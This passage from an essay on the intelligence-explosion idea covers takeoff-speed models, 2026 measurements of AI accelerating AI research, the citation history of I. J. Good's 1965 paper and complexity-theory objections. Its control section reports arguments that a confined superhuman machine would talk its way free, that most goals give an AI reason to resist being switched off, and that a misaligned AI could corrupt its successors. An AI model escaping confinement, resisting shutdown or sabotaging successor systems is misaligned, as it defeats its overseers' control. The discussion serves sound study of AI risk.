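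The result depends almost entirely on the last assumption. The next table changes only how recalcitrance varies with intelligence and keeps the rest of the example the same, including the growth rate at the crossover.

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/I$, as in Bostrom's example | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Falls as $1/I^{0.8}$ | 8 months | 23 months |
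| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to $I$ | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The first doubling takes about twice as long in the slowest case as in the fastest, but a thousandfold increase takes more than a thousand times as long. An observer who had timed only the first doubling could predict little about later growth.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Developers could give an AI more hardware, or let it read everything in the Library of Congress. If it began as a brain emulation, they could simplify the simulation to make it faster. A single missing insight might also be the only remaining obstacle. Thorstad accepts that some of these improvements are likely but doubts that they would last long enough. Humanity already has the knowledge in the library, for instance, and has made only limited progress with it.

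### One project or a whole economy

Hanson argued from economic history. In a 2008 article, *Economics of the Singularity*, he estimated that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each transition therefore made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast. A third jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

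He also explained how a third jump could happen. A person takes decades to raise and train, but once software can do a person's work, factories can add workers by making computers. In a 1998 model of such an economy, output doubles every few months. No machine in the model is smarter than a person, so it resembles Solomonoff's growing community more than Good's explosion. Two past jumps are a small sample for predicting a third, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

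Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on a blog in 2008, and they disagreed most about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself from obscurity to dominance before anyone else caught up. Hanson thought progress came from many small innovations, most of which any one project would have to get from others, so a project that traded and copied innovations would outgrow one that tried to invent everything itself. Yudkowsky replied that past growth is a poor guide because people could never use the gains from farming or science to make their neurons faster or their brains bigger.

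Events since then support parts of both positions. AI companies depend on chipmakers, power stations and investors, as Hanson would expect. Cunningham and colleagues include this wider economy in one of their models, where more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. They regard this loop as clearly under way at individual companies. On the other hand, AI now helps to improve AI, and Ord points out that faster progress widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

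### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may reach roughly human level, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several tenfold increases. He considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks its defenders must provide correspondingly strong evidence.

Thorstad's central objection is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while the growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad attributes this pattern to the problems rather than the researchers, so he thinks replacing people with machines would not solve it.

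He also expects bottlenecks, since one step that nobody can speed up delays everything that depends on it. Physics is another limit, because the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and chips are already hard to cool.

Thorstad adds that hyperbolic growth has tended not to last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in November 2026. When that month came, a little over eight billion people were alive. The growth rate had begun to fall within a few years of the forecast, though the population has more than doubled since.

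Thorstad's most distinctive argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad doubts that anyone believes this. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

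Defenders can answer the point about ideas with the same evidence that Thorstad uses. The chip figures, when applied to Solomonoff's equations, showed that growth can still be hyperbolic as research gets steadily harder, as long as the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly argues that standard economic growth models in which ideas get harder to find still predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labour. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce twice as much, and better ideas raise output further, so each round of investment can pay for a larger one.

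The same evidence weakens Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. Bostrom inferred falling recalcitrance from Moore's law by assuming that research effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad is right that it rose eighteenfold, but his conclusion that recalcitrance also rose doesn't fit Bostrom's definition, which is the effort needed for one more unit, not one more per cent. The number of transistors per chip rose about three-million-fold while research rose eighteenfold, so each additional transistor took far less effort. Correcting for the rise in research changes Bostrom's $1/I$ to about $1/I^{0.8}$ (the second row of the recalcitrance table) and delays thousandfold growth by only five months.

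That calculation treats transistors as a measure of intelligence, but Thorstad denies that they are one. The dispute therefore depends on his claim that intelligence has grown slowly, and that claim depends on the choice of scale. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which Ord points out is the logarithm of a more basic measure. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Progress in chess is therefore linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds, and neither description is uniquely correct. A loop of self-improvement depends on how much AI research a system can do, which neither scale measures.

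Some defenders also claim less. Thorstad argues against growth through several tenfold increases in intelligence. A takeoff that squeezed ten years of progress into one and then stopped would fall far short of that, but would still leave governments and companies very little time to react. His objections about bottlenecks and physical limits are weaker against a short burst than against unlimited growth.

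### Software on the chips that already exist

Solomonoff's feedback loop depended on cheaper hardware, so each round had to wait for new chips. The Forethought papers instead analyze what would happen if AI improved only its software. A better training method can produce a more capable AI on the same chips, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies. These extra copies can look for further improvements without waiting for new chips to be made.

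The models depend mainly on a returns parameter, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It corresponds to $\lambda/\beta$, the ratio that determined the outcome of Solomonoff's forecast. Here too, $r$ must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

Eth and Davidson put $r$ between 1 and 4. Tadepalli collects other estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research organization Epoch AI. The last column of the table gives the time for ten doublings of efficiency, a thousandfold gain, if the first doubling takes a month. The calculation assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the research done and that nothing else slows progress.

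| Estimate | $r$ | Range | Based on | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess | 21 months |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Efficiency of AI models | 8 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision | 6 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision | 6 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models | 3.5 months |

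All but one of the central estimates of $r$ are above 1, but all but one of the ranges extend below it. Whether $r$ exceeds 1 may matter less than participants in the debate suggest, because even with $r$ at 0.83, a thousandfold gain takes less than two years. The doublings get slower, but the tenth doubling still takes only three and a half months. With $r$ at 1.89, it takes less than two days.

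The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that the first doubling takes one month. By a common estimate, the efficiency of AI software has been tripling every year, or doubling every seven and a half months. A first doubling in one month therefore assumes that full automation immediately makes research seven or eight times as fast. If automation only doubled the speed, every duration in the last column would be almost four times as long.

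Davidson and Houlden treat this initial speed-up as a separate quantity. They also allow for duplicated effort among the AI researchers and for an eventual limit to software efficiency. Once AI can fully automate AI research, they think such an explosion is about 60 per cent likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent likely to compress more than ten. These probabilities depend partly on judgements about inputs that nobody has measured well.

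Tadepalli's own model adds a second condition, so that an explosion requires both software efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do to improve fast enough. More efficient software allows more copies of the AI to do research, but they get stuck if some tasks still need people. A wider range lets AI take over those tasks, but the same number of copies then has more work to cover.

Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to estimate how fast competence is widening. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still have to do. This gives returns of 3.45 on competence, well above the threshold of 1, compared with 1.07 on efficiency.

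Efficiency is therefore the likelier obstacle. It was the only obstacle to an explosion in 37 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, which varied all the inputs at random. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurred in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Across all the simulations, the share was 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the spread of the published estimates.

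Critics of these models mostly point to computing power, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside final training runs. Attempts to measure how far extra thinking can replace experiments have been inconclusive, and Tadepalli's model leaves experiments out. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need and shorten training runs, which take months. Ord accepts that efficiency can shorten training but expects the time to reach some minimum.

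Another objection is that past software progress may have depended on the growth of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better algorithms improved efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods help mainly at ever larger scales, their gains will shrink once the supply of chips stops growing. However, companies may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they might find methods that don't depend on increasing scale.

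Ord also questions whether some of these models describe an intelligence explosion. If $r$ measures only efficiency, the result is a vast number of researchers no cleverer than the first, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". Hutter made the same distinction between speed and intelligence in 2012. Ord regards such models as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

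### How far AI speeds up AI research

By 2026 some of these quantities could be measured at the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, states that AI was already speeding up the company's work but could not yet develop its own successor. According to Fortune's (2026) report on it, Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before 2025.

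Writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount, and estimates of productivity gains are lower than those for code output. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated about four times. But people are poor judges of this. When METR timed experienced programmers in early 2025, they took longer with AI than without it, yet believed it had saved them time.

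Other evidence depends less on opinion. Anthropic compared its AI's decisions about the next step in a research project with those of its researchers. The AI's decisions were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for writing code had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company would be unlikely to use so much computing this way if it didn't help.

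Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to work out whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. They take the returns to research to be 1, so the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points in turn double research productivity, a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

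Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity went from no gain to four times the old level over that period, each point raised it by about 9 per cent. With METR's highest figure, a doubling, each point raised it by only about 4 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating on its own, although the feedback loop seemed to be getting stronger.

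The conclusion depends on the returns to research. If they are 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the requirement falls to roughly 8 per cent a point, and the 9 per cent just meets it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, so the figure for the latest point may be higher.

Even a self-sustaining loop might last only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, that share can at most double. AI may also advance fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and more slowly in work that is harder to judge. AI research could then accelerate more than the rest of science.

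Good wrote "unquestionably", but later forecasters give probabilities, which vary widely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of AI that could do every task better than people. In a small METR study in 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. These forecasts concern different events, and Clark's could come true without an explosion if the successor were only slightly better.

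### From the last invention to the problem of control

Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine might explain how to keep it under control. Vinge did not believe such a machine would be anyone's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits". He complained that Good had described the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. That is a reasonable criticism of the 1965 passage, but not of Good's 1970 paper, which describes a machine that recommends its own operators.

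Vinge also rejected the obvious precautions. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, the captives could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He thought that building strict rules into a machine would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind without them. Laws against building such a machine, he argued, would only ensure that somebody else built it first.

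Chalmers considered a stricter form of confinement, a virtual world from which no information could escape. He recognized that this would be pointless, because people could learn nothing from a machine they could not observe. He also discussed giving the machine suitable values from the start. Yudkowsky, too, thought that whether a takeoff was good or bad would depend on the AI's goals, and therefore on whether its programmers had worked out how to choose them.

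Bostrom argued that the speed of takeoff makes control urgent. If an AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or months, one project may become too powerful to stop before anyone else can respond. He also argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. People would then have to get its goals right before takeoff, with no second attempt.

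Thorstad replies that this argument is much weaker without rapid growth, because rivals would have time to catch up and people would have time to learn. Anyone who still expected a catastrophe would have to show how less powerful machines could cause one. This is true of Bostrom's argument about a single dominant project, but some of the older worries don't depend on speed. Good's machine gained its power by giving advice that people chose to follow, and Vinge's competitors would prefer the less restricted machine even if progress were slow.

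Automated AI research adds dangers of its own. Ord points out that if one AI with the wrong goals builds the next, it could deliberately corrupt every system that follows. Larger jumps between models would also give society less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately capable ones. He suggests that governments or companies could limit how much AI may improve in a month, or require a pause when it reaches certain levels. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes a 2025 blog post in which OpenAI also called recursive self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers did not share what they knew about it.

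Scientific American reports that in June 2026 Anthropic, which was automating its own research, argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic wanted time for safety research and institutions to catch up. Good, by contrast, had called for an ultraintelligent machine to be built early because he thought human survival depended on it.

To use such an option well, people would need to know when the loop was becoming dangerous. Ord proposes that companies report how long each generation of AI takes to train, since that time would have to keep shrinking in a runaway. But he also shows that even a complete record of past returns cannot establish whether a process will explode.

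## How Good's paper became the standard citation

Most later writers on takeoff trace the idea to Good, and nearly all of them cite the same few sentences of his 1965 paper. Barrat observed in 2013 that discussions of AI and the singularity rarely omit the passage. Good had published the argument twice before, and he wrote more about the dangers of an intelligence explosion in 1970.

In an interview recorded in December 1993 and published as *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good recalled that the perceptron and Hebb's book had provoked him to write the paper. He also described his subassembly theory and the tiny radio transmitters. Neither he nor Banks mentioned an intelligence explosion anywhere in the interview's 19 pages.

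### Clarke, Kubrick and Minsky

In September 1965 the director Stanley Kubrick was preparing *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on its crew. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* reproduces a memo in which he asked a colleague for someone with an eye on the future of computers, perhaps on loan from IBM in England. Good was at Oxford and had consulted for IBM, but there is no evidence that the memo led to him. The Guardian's obituary of Good suggests that his writings on intelligent machines made him the obvious choice, which is a reasonable guess.

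Accounts conflict on when Good advised Kubrick. Virginia Tech says he went briefly to Hollywood in 1967, and The Telegraph's obituary, *Professor Jack Good*, calls the work one of his first assignments in America. But Banks printed a photograph of Good at the studios in Borehamwood, near London, while the film was in production. Good moved to Virginia in July 1967 and, according to Barrat, returned to Britain only once, in 1983. The photograph must date from before the move, so he was probably advising Kubrick while he was still at Oxford. He may have gone to Hollywood as well.

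Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, written alongside the film, describes an imaginary breakthrough of the 1980s in which Good and Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, show how neural networks can be generated automatically. The Telegraph also reports that Clarke quoted Good's paper in the novel to explain HAL's mind, but the novel contains this fictional breakthrough instead. It made Good's name known to a great many readers, but for neural networks rather than the intelligence explosion. HAL never designs a better computer, and the story doesn't depend on any machine being able to do so.

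Clarke gave the explosion argument a mass audience with *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy in 1968. He predicted "a kind of chain reaction" once machines became intelligent, because they would rapidly improve themselves. Within a few generations of computers, each lasting perhaps a few months, a "mental explosion" would occur, and merely intelligent machines would give way to ultraintelligent ones. Clarke therefore treated ultraintelligent machines as the result of the explosion, rather than its starting point as Good had.

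Clarke then introduced Good and quoted his remark that to build such a machine would be "playing with fire", as people had done before to keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals. He also quoted Good's line about the last invention, but without the condition that the machine be docile. The conclusions of Good's paper also omit that condition, and Clarke's wording is closer to them than to the famous passage. Clarke focused on the word "need". If people no longer needed to invent or to work, they would have to decide what they were for, and much of the article is about unemployment, leisure and how many people an automated world would have room for.

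The article also quotes Minsky, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He doubted that people could always compete with them, and he left open whether people could keep control, "assuming that we would want to". Minsky was better known in AI than Good, and his remark is just as short, but it doesn't explain how machines would overtake people. It doesn't mention machines designing other machines, so it was less useful to anyone arguing that the change would be fast.

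Clarke never gave the title of Good's 1965 paper. The only title he mentioned was "Can an Android Feel Pain?", so readers looking for the argument would not have known which paper to read.

### Vinge, the Singularity Institute and the philosophers

Vinge quoted the passage, including the condition, in his 1993 essay for a NASA symposium. The essay was soon free to read online, so people could copy Good's words without finding a volume of *Advances in Computers*, though it is not known how many did. Vinge's term, the singularity, became much more popular than Good's, but his essay linked the two terms.

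The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reversed the emphasis. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) opens with Good and his term "intelligence explosion". It treats "the Singularity" as a later name for the same thing, although Vinge had made unpredictability part of that term's meaning. It also summarizes Good as describing machines that make themselves smarter, whereas he described machines that design other machines.

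IEET's 2011 article *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* also takes the term from Good. It credits him with the view that a human-level AI would probably far surpass humans in a short time, though his passage neither starts from human-level AI nor gives a timescale. The passage is so short that readers can easily fill its gaps with their own assumptions.

The institute also ran a fellowship programme and the annual Singularity Summits. Chalmers spoke at the summit in 2009 and presented Good's argument in a philosophy journal article the following year. Bostrom quoted the passage in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* in 2014 and called it "oft-cited".

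Both 2009 newspaper obituaries of Good still mention the 1965 paper only in connection with Kubrick's film, and neither explains what an intelligence explosion is.

### Was the paper a sleeping beauty?

Crossref, a registry where publishers record articles and the works they cite, had counted 312 citations of Good's paper by spring 2026, or about five a year since 1965. That is modest for a paper with such a widely quoted passage. But Crossref counts only references that publishers have deposited, so it probably misses magazine articles, web essays and papers that institutes publish themselves. Clarke, Vinge and the Singularity Institute all spread the argument in such places.

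People who study citations call a paper a sleeping beauty if it attracts little notice for a long time and then a great deal. Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, turned this into a score. On a graph of a paper's citations per year, they draw a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. The score adds up how far the paper falls short of that line each year:

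$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ after publication, $t_m$ is the peak year and $\ell_t$ is the height of the line. Dividing by $c_t$ gives a shortfall more weight in years when the paper got hardly any citations.

Suppose a paper peaks at 10 citations in its tenth year. If it had none before that, $B$ is 45. If it had two in every earlier year, $B$ is 18, and if its citations rose by one each year, $B$ is zero. The year of awakening is the one in which its citation curve is furthest below the line. Ke and colleagues found no natural cut-off between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, though their most extreme cases have $B$ values in the thousands.

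A total of 312 citations is compatible with very different scores, and we would need the yearly figures to tell which is right. If Good's paper had received one citation a year until 2005, and the number had then climbed steadily to 25 in 2025, it would have about that total, with a $B$ of about 350 and an awakening in 2005. If the number had instead climbed steadily from zero in 1965 to about ten in 2025, the total would be the same but $B$ would be zero.

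The other evidence suggests a late awakening. The explosion is missing from the 1993 interview and from the obituaries of 2009, and most of the prominent uses of the passage date from 2010 or later. But "ignored for decades" is an exaggeration. Campaigne credited Good with the last invention in 1964, and Clarke described the idea in Playboy four years later. A citation index is unlikely to include a talk or a magazine article, so a high $B$ would overstate the neglect. Citations also don't show which part of the paper people used, and an early one might well have been for the theory of subassemblies.

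### The paper that stayed asleep

Good's 1970 paper says far more about control than his 1965 paper, but Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that his own forthcoming article would be the first to cite it for its discussion of machine superintelligence. In that article, Muehlhauser and Salamon list it among earlier discussions, together with Good's 1965 paper and Solomonoff's essay. Muehlhauser may have missed earlier citations, but other writers' work is consistent with his claim. Yudkowsky and colleagues cite only the 1965 paper, in an article about the dangers that Good discussed in 1970. Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the disturbing consequences, which suggests that Vinge did not know the 1970 paper either.

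The 1970 paper did briefly attract attention, but for some details Good had let slip about his secret wartime work with Turing. Thirty years passed before the Singularity Institute took on much the same job as the association he had proposed.

So neither Good's reputation nor the quality of his thinking about control can explain why people cite one paper and not the other. But the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. The later paper appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, where few people interested in AI would look. According to its abstract, Good only mentioned "a previously published argument" for the ultraintelligent machine, so a careful reader would have gone back to the 1965 paper. Much of the rest was a history of computers and a list of their future uses.

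### What the passage had that Solomonoff's equations lacked

The best-supported explanation for why people cite the 1965 paper is its use of the name "intelligence explosion". Anyone who uses this as a technical term has a reason to cite the person who coined it, and Yudkowsky and colleagues and the IEET article both explicitly cite Good for that reason. Good's 1962 essay makes much the same argument in a book for general readers, but it describes an explosive development "in science", and later writers seldom cite it. This also counts against the idea that people cite the 1965 paper simply because it came first, since anyone looking for the earliest statement would cite the IBM lecture.

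Solomonoff coined the term "infinity point" for a date in his equations, but in his essay's abstract he describes the process itself only as "extremely rapid technological growth". Yudkowsky and colleagues do not cite him, although they discuss the question his equations address, how fast an intelligence explosion would go.

Good's line about the last invention spread before the term "intelligence explosion" did. Campaigne and Clarke both used the line in the 1960s, and Barrat adapted it for the title of his book, *Our Final Invention*. This is good evidence that people found it memorable. It is less clear whether the line led people to cite the paper, since Clarke quoted it without giving the source.

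Brevity must have helped, because Vinge and Bostrom could print Good's whole argument in a paragraph, while Solomonoff's needs two differential equations and pages of explanation. But there is no way to tell whether Solomonoff would have been cited more if he had also written three good sentences, and short remarks by other people did not become the standard reference. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning in which Turing asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. The warning is as brief as Good's passage and Turing was more famous, but like Minsky's remark, it does not describe a machine designing another.

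The idea that Good's connection with Turing made the paper famous is mostly conjecture. Bostrom introduces Good as the chief statistician of Turing's code-breaking team, Wilks names the two men in the same sentence, and Barrat writes several pages on Bletchley Park before admitting that there is "no straight conceptual line" from there to the intelligence explosion. But these writers already knew the passage and used the connection to introduce its author. The connection can't have helped in 1968, when the wartime work was still secret. Clarke described Turing's test for machine thought and quoted Good in the same article without linking the two men. And if the connection were enough to make a paper famous, the one in which Good let the secret slip should be better known.

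Good had thought about how credit is given, a subject he called kudology. He told Banks that an idea is often "overlooked for decades and then rediscovered", sometimes because its author published it in the wrong place or did little to publicize it. One of his examples was the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to break a signal into its frequencies. Good had published a method for it in 1958. The physicist Richard Garwin had come to dinner the year before, and Good had meant to tell him about the method but did not like to change the subject. Garwin later became what Good called an "entrepreneur and missionary" for the version that James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, and he told Good that he could have been publicizing Good's method instead.

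Vinge and the Singularity Institute publicized Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, much as Garwin had publicized Cooley and Tukey's algorithm. Solomonoff had no comparable promoter. Even when Hutter presented "Solomonoff's law" to his readers, he used Yudkowsky's wording.

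## Why the early proponents were more eminent than the later ones

Vinge, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute did most to spread Good's argument, but none of them had Good's standing as a scientist. On LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, a critic told Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his own model of an intelligence explosion, that the idea's most impressive proponents were also its earliest. The critic argued that this was because the idea is older than complexity theory, the study of how much work a computer must do to solve a problem, which he said limits any explosion. Shulman instead attributed the pattern to disappointment with AI. He thought that talk of an intelligence explosion became damaging for researchers after the field fell short of its early promise.

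They also disagreed about Hutter, who wrote 47 years after Good. If he counts as a proponent, at least one eminent proponent came late. Hanson thought that, apart from his own, Hutter's reply to Chalmers was the best of the thirteen in the journal. He noted in *Hutter on Singularity* that Hutter wasn't sure anything could be much more intelligent than a person, as opposed to faster. That is a good reason not to count him as a proponent. But Hutter expected computing to explode, and he described an outward explosion that people might not survive. He is best counted as a proponent of a speed explosion who was undecided about an intelligence explosion.

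### Eminence and influence

The critic's remark is about the proponents themselves, though readers could easily mistake it for a claim about their texts. The early proponents may have been more distinguished than the later ones without having more influence.

The early proponents were less distinguished at the time than they look now. Good's wartime work was still secret in 1965, and Solomonoff had no university post in 1985. Turing and von Neumann were already famous around 1950, but neither stated the whole argument. The pattern reverses further back, since Thornton, Butler and Campbell were not scientists.

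Good's paper gave later writers a name for the idea and a passage to quote, but for decades it had little effect on what anyone did. The later proponents had more effect on events. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the industry in human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, because Yudkowsky was by then campaigning to have such companies shut down. But if Altman was even half right, Yudkowsky, who has no degree, did more than Good to bring about the machines that Good imagined.

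So the claim about influence is mostly wrong, but the claim about eminence is roughly right from about 1970 to 2010 and needs explaining.

### P, NP and the limits of search

The critic is right about the dates. Good finished his paper in 1964. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed how to classify problems by the time a computer needs to solve them, and Jack Edmonds proposed that a method is practical if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Problems that have such a method make up the class P. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly, whether or not it can find one. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a fast method for one particular problem in NP would give a fast method for all of them. Researchers soon found many more problems with this property, which they call NP-complete.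 Nearly all specialists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no fast method exists for any NP-complete problem.

One NP-complete problem is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. Anyone can check a proposed selection by adding it up. But finding one by trying every selection can take a computer up to $2^n$ attempts for a list of $n$ numbers, so each extra number doubles the work. If a computer can handle at most 50 numbers in a given time, one a thousand times as fast can handle about 60, and one a million times as fast about 70.

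If designing a better AI is like this, an enormous increase in computing produces only a small improvement in design. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, raised a version of the complexity objection in his reply to Chalmers, which appeared in the same set of replies as Hutter's.

The objection is serious, but steeply rising difficulty doesn't rule out an explosion, because the machines' speed may rise just as steeply. Suppose each new design takes twice as much searching as the one before, and the first takes a year. If each design also makes the machines three times as fast, the second takes eight months, the third a little over five, and infinitely many designs fit into three years. If each makes them only one and a half times as fast, the rounds get longer, and the tenth takes 13 years. The difficulty doubles each time in both cases, so whether there is an explosion depends on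 how much faster each design makes the machines, which complexity theory does not determine.

A better method can also help far more than a faster machine. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni found that a computer can split the list of numbers in half, work out the possible totals for each half and look for a pair that fits. This takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. With enough memory, a computer that could manage 50 numbers by trying every selection can manage nearly 100 with this method. It would have to be about a thousand trillion times as fast to get that far the old way. The problem is still NP-complete, and the new method also takes too long if the list is long enough. But a machine that is good at finding better methods could make a lot of progress before it reached that limit.

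Shulman answered the critic with the example of chess, where a player can beat every opponent without searching perfectly. Chess is a strong example because it is even harder in theory than the problems in NP are thought to be. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board, yet programs still beat the best human players.

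Chess shows how both can be true. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A good program can ignore most of them, but each further half-move still multiplies its work by about six, so a thousand times the computing lets it look only four half-moves further ahead. Yet as a rough rule of thumb, each doubling of speed adds about 50 rating points. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, or 500 points, which turns an even match into one where the faster program is favored by about 18 to 1.

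Computational complexity also limits people. Nobody has shown that research requires exact solutions to large NP-complete problems, and human researchers have made progress without being able to produce them. Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition of an intelligence explosion requires only that machines far surpass humanity fairly quickly, which they could do without being able to solve such problems exactly.

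The complexity explanation is even weaker as an account of why eminent people stopped supporting the idea, because some of those who knew complexity theory best went on supporting it. Solomonoff's work in the 1980s drew on a search method by Leonid Levin, who had discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook and published both results in one 1973 paper. Hutter had written about the fastest possible algorithm for any well-defined problem. David McAllester, whose ideas influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, expects machines to design and build better versions of themselves, according to a newspaper report that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, shared a best-paper award at a leading theory conference in 2011 for a fast algorithm. In 2018 he argued that AI would speed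 up the whole economy, though more gradually than Yudkowsky expected.

Some complexity theorists were unpersuaded, though not necessarily because of complexity theory. Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* in 2008 to explain why he didn't spend his life worrying about the singularity. He said his main reason was that vastly easier questions came first and nobody could answer those either, which was also why he didn't spend his life on P versus NP. This was a judgement about how far off the problem was, which he could revise as AI improved. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

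A more awkward problem for the explosion argument is that researchers can divide up their work only so far. Epoch AI points out that a second copy of the same blueprint is worth nothing, so extra researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results. The standard growth models and Solomonoff's equations assume that this is always possible, however many researchers there are. But if each of a project's hundred steps depends on the result of the one before, ten thousand copies of a scientist will finish it no sooner than one would. A scientist who thinks ten thousand times as fast would still help, at least until an experiment has to run. The objection therefore applies more strongly to Solomonoff's version, which multiplies researchers, than to Yudkowsky's series of doublings, which speeds them up.

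### Disappointment with AI

In the 1960s, leading AI researchers made forecasts as bold as Good's. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In November 1970, shortly after Minsky won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. A few months later it would reach genius level, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". This amounts to a forecast of an intelligence explosion, though Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

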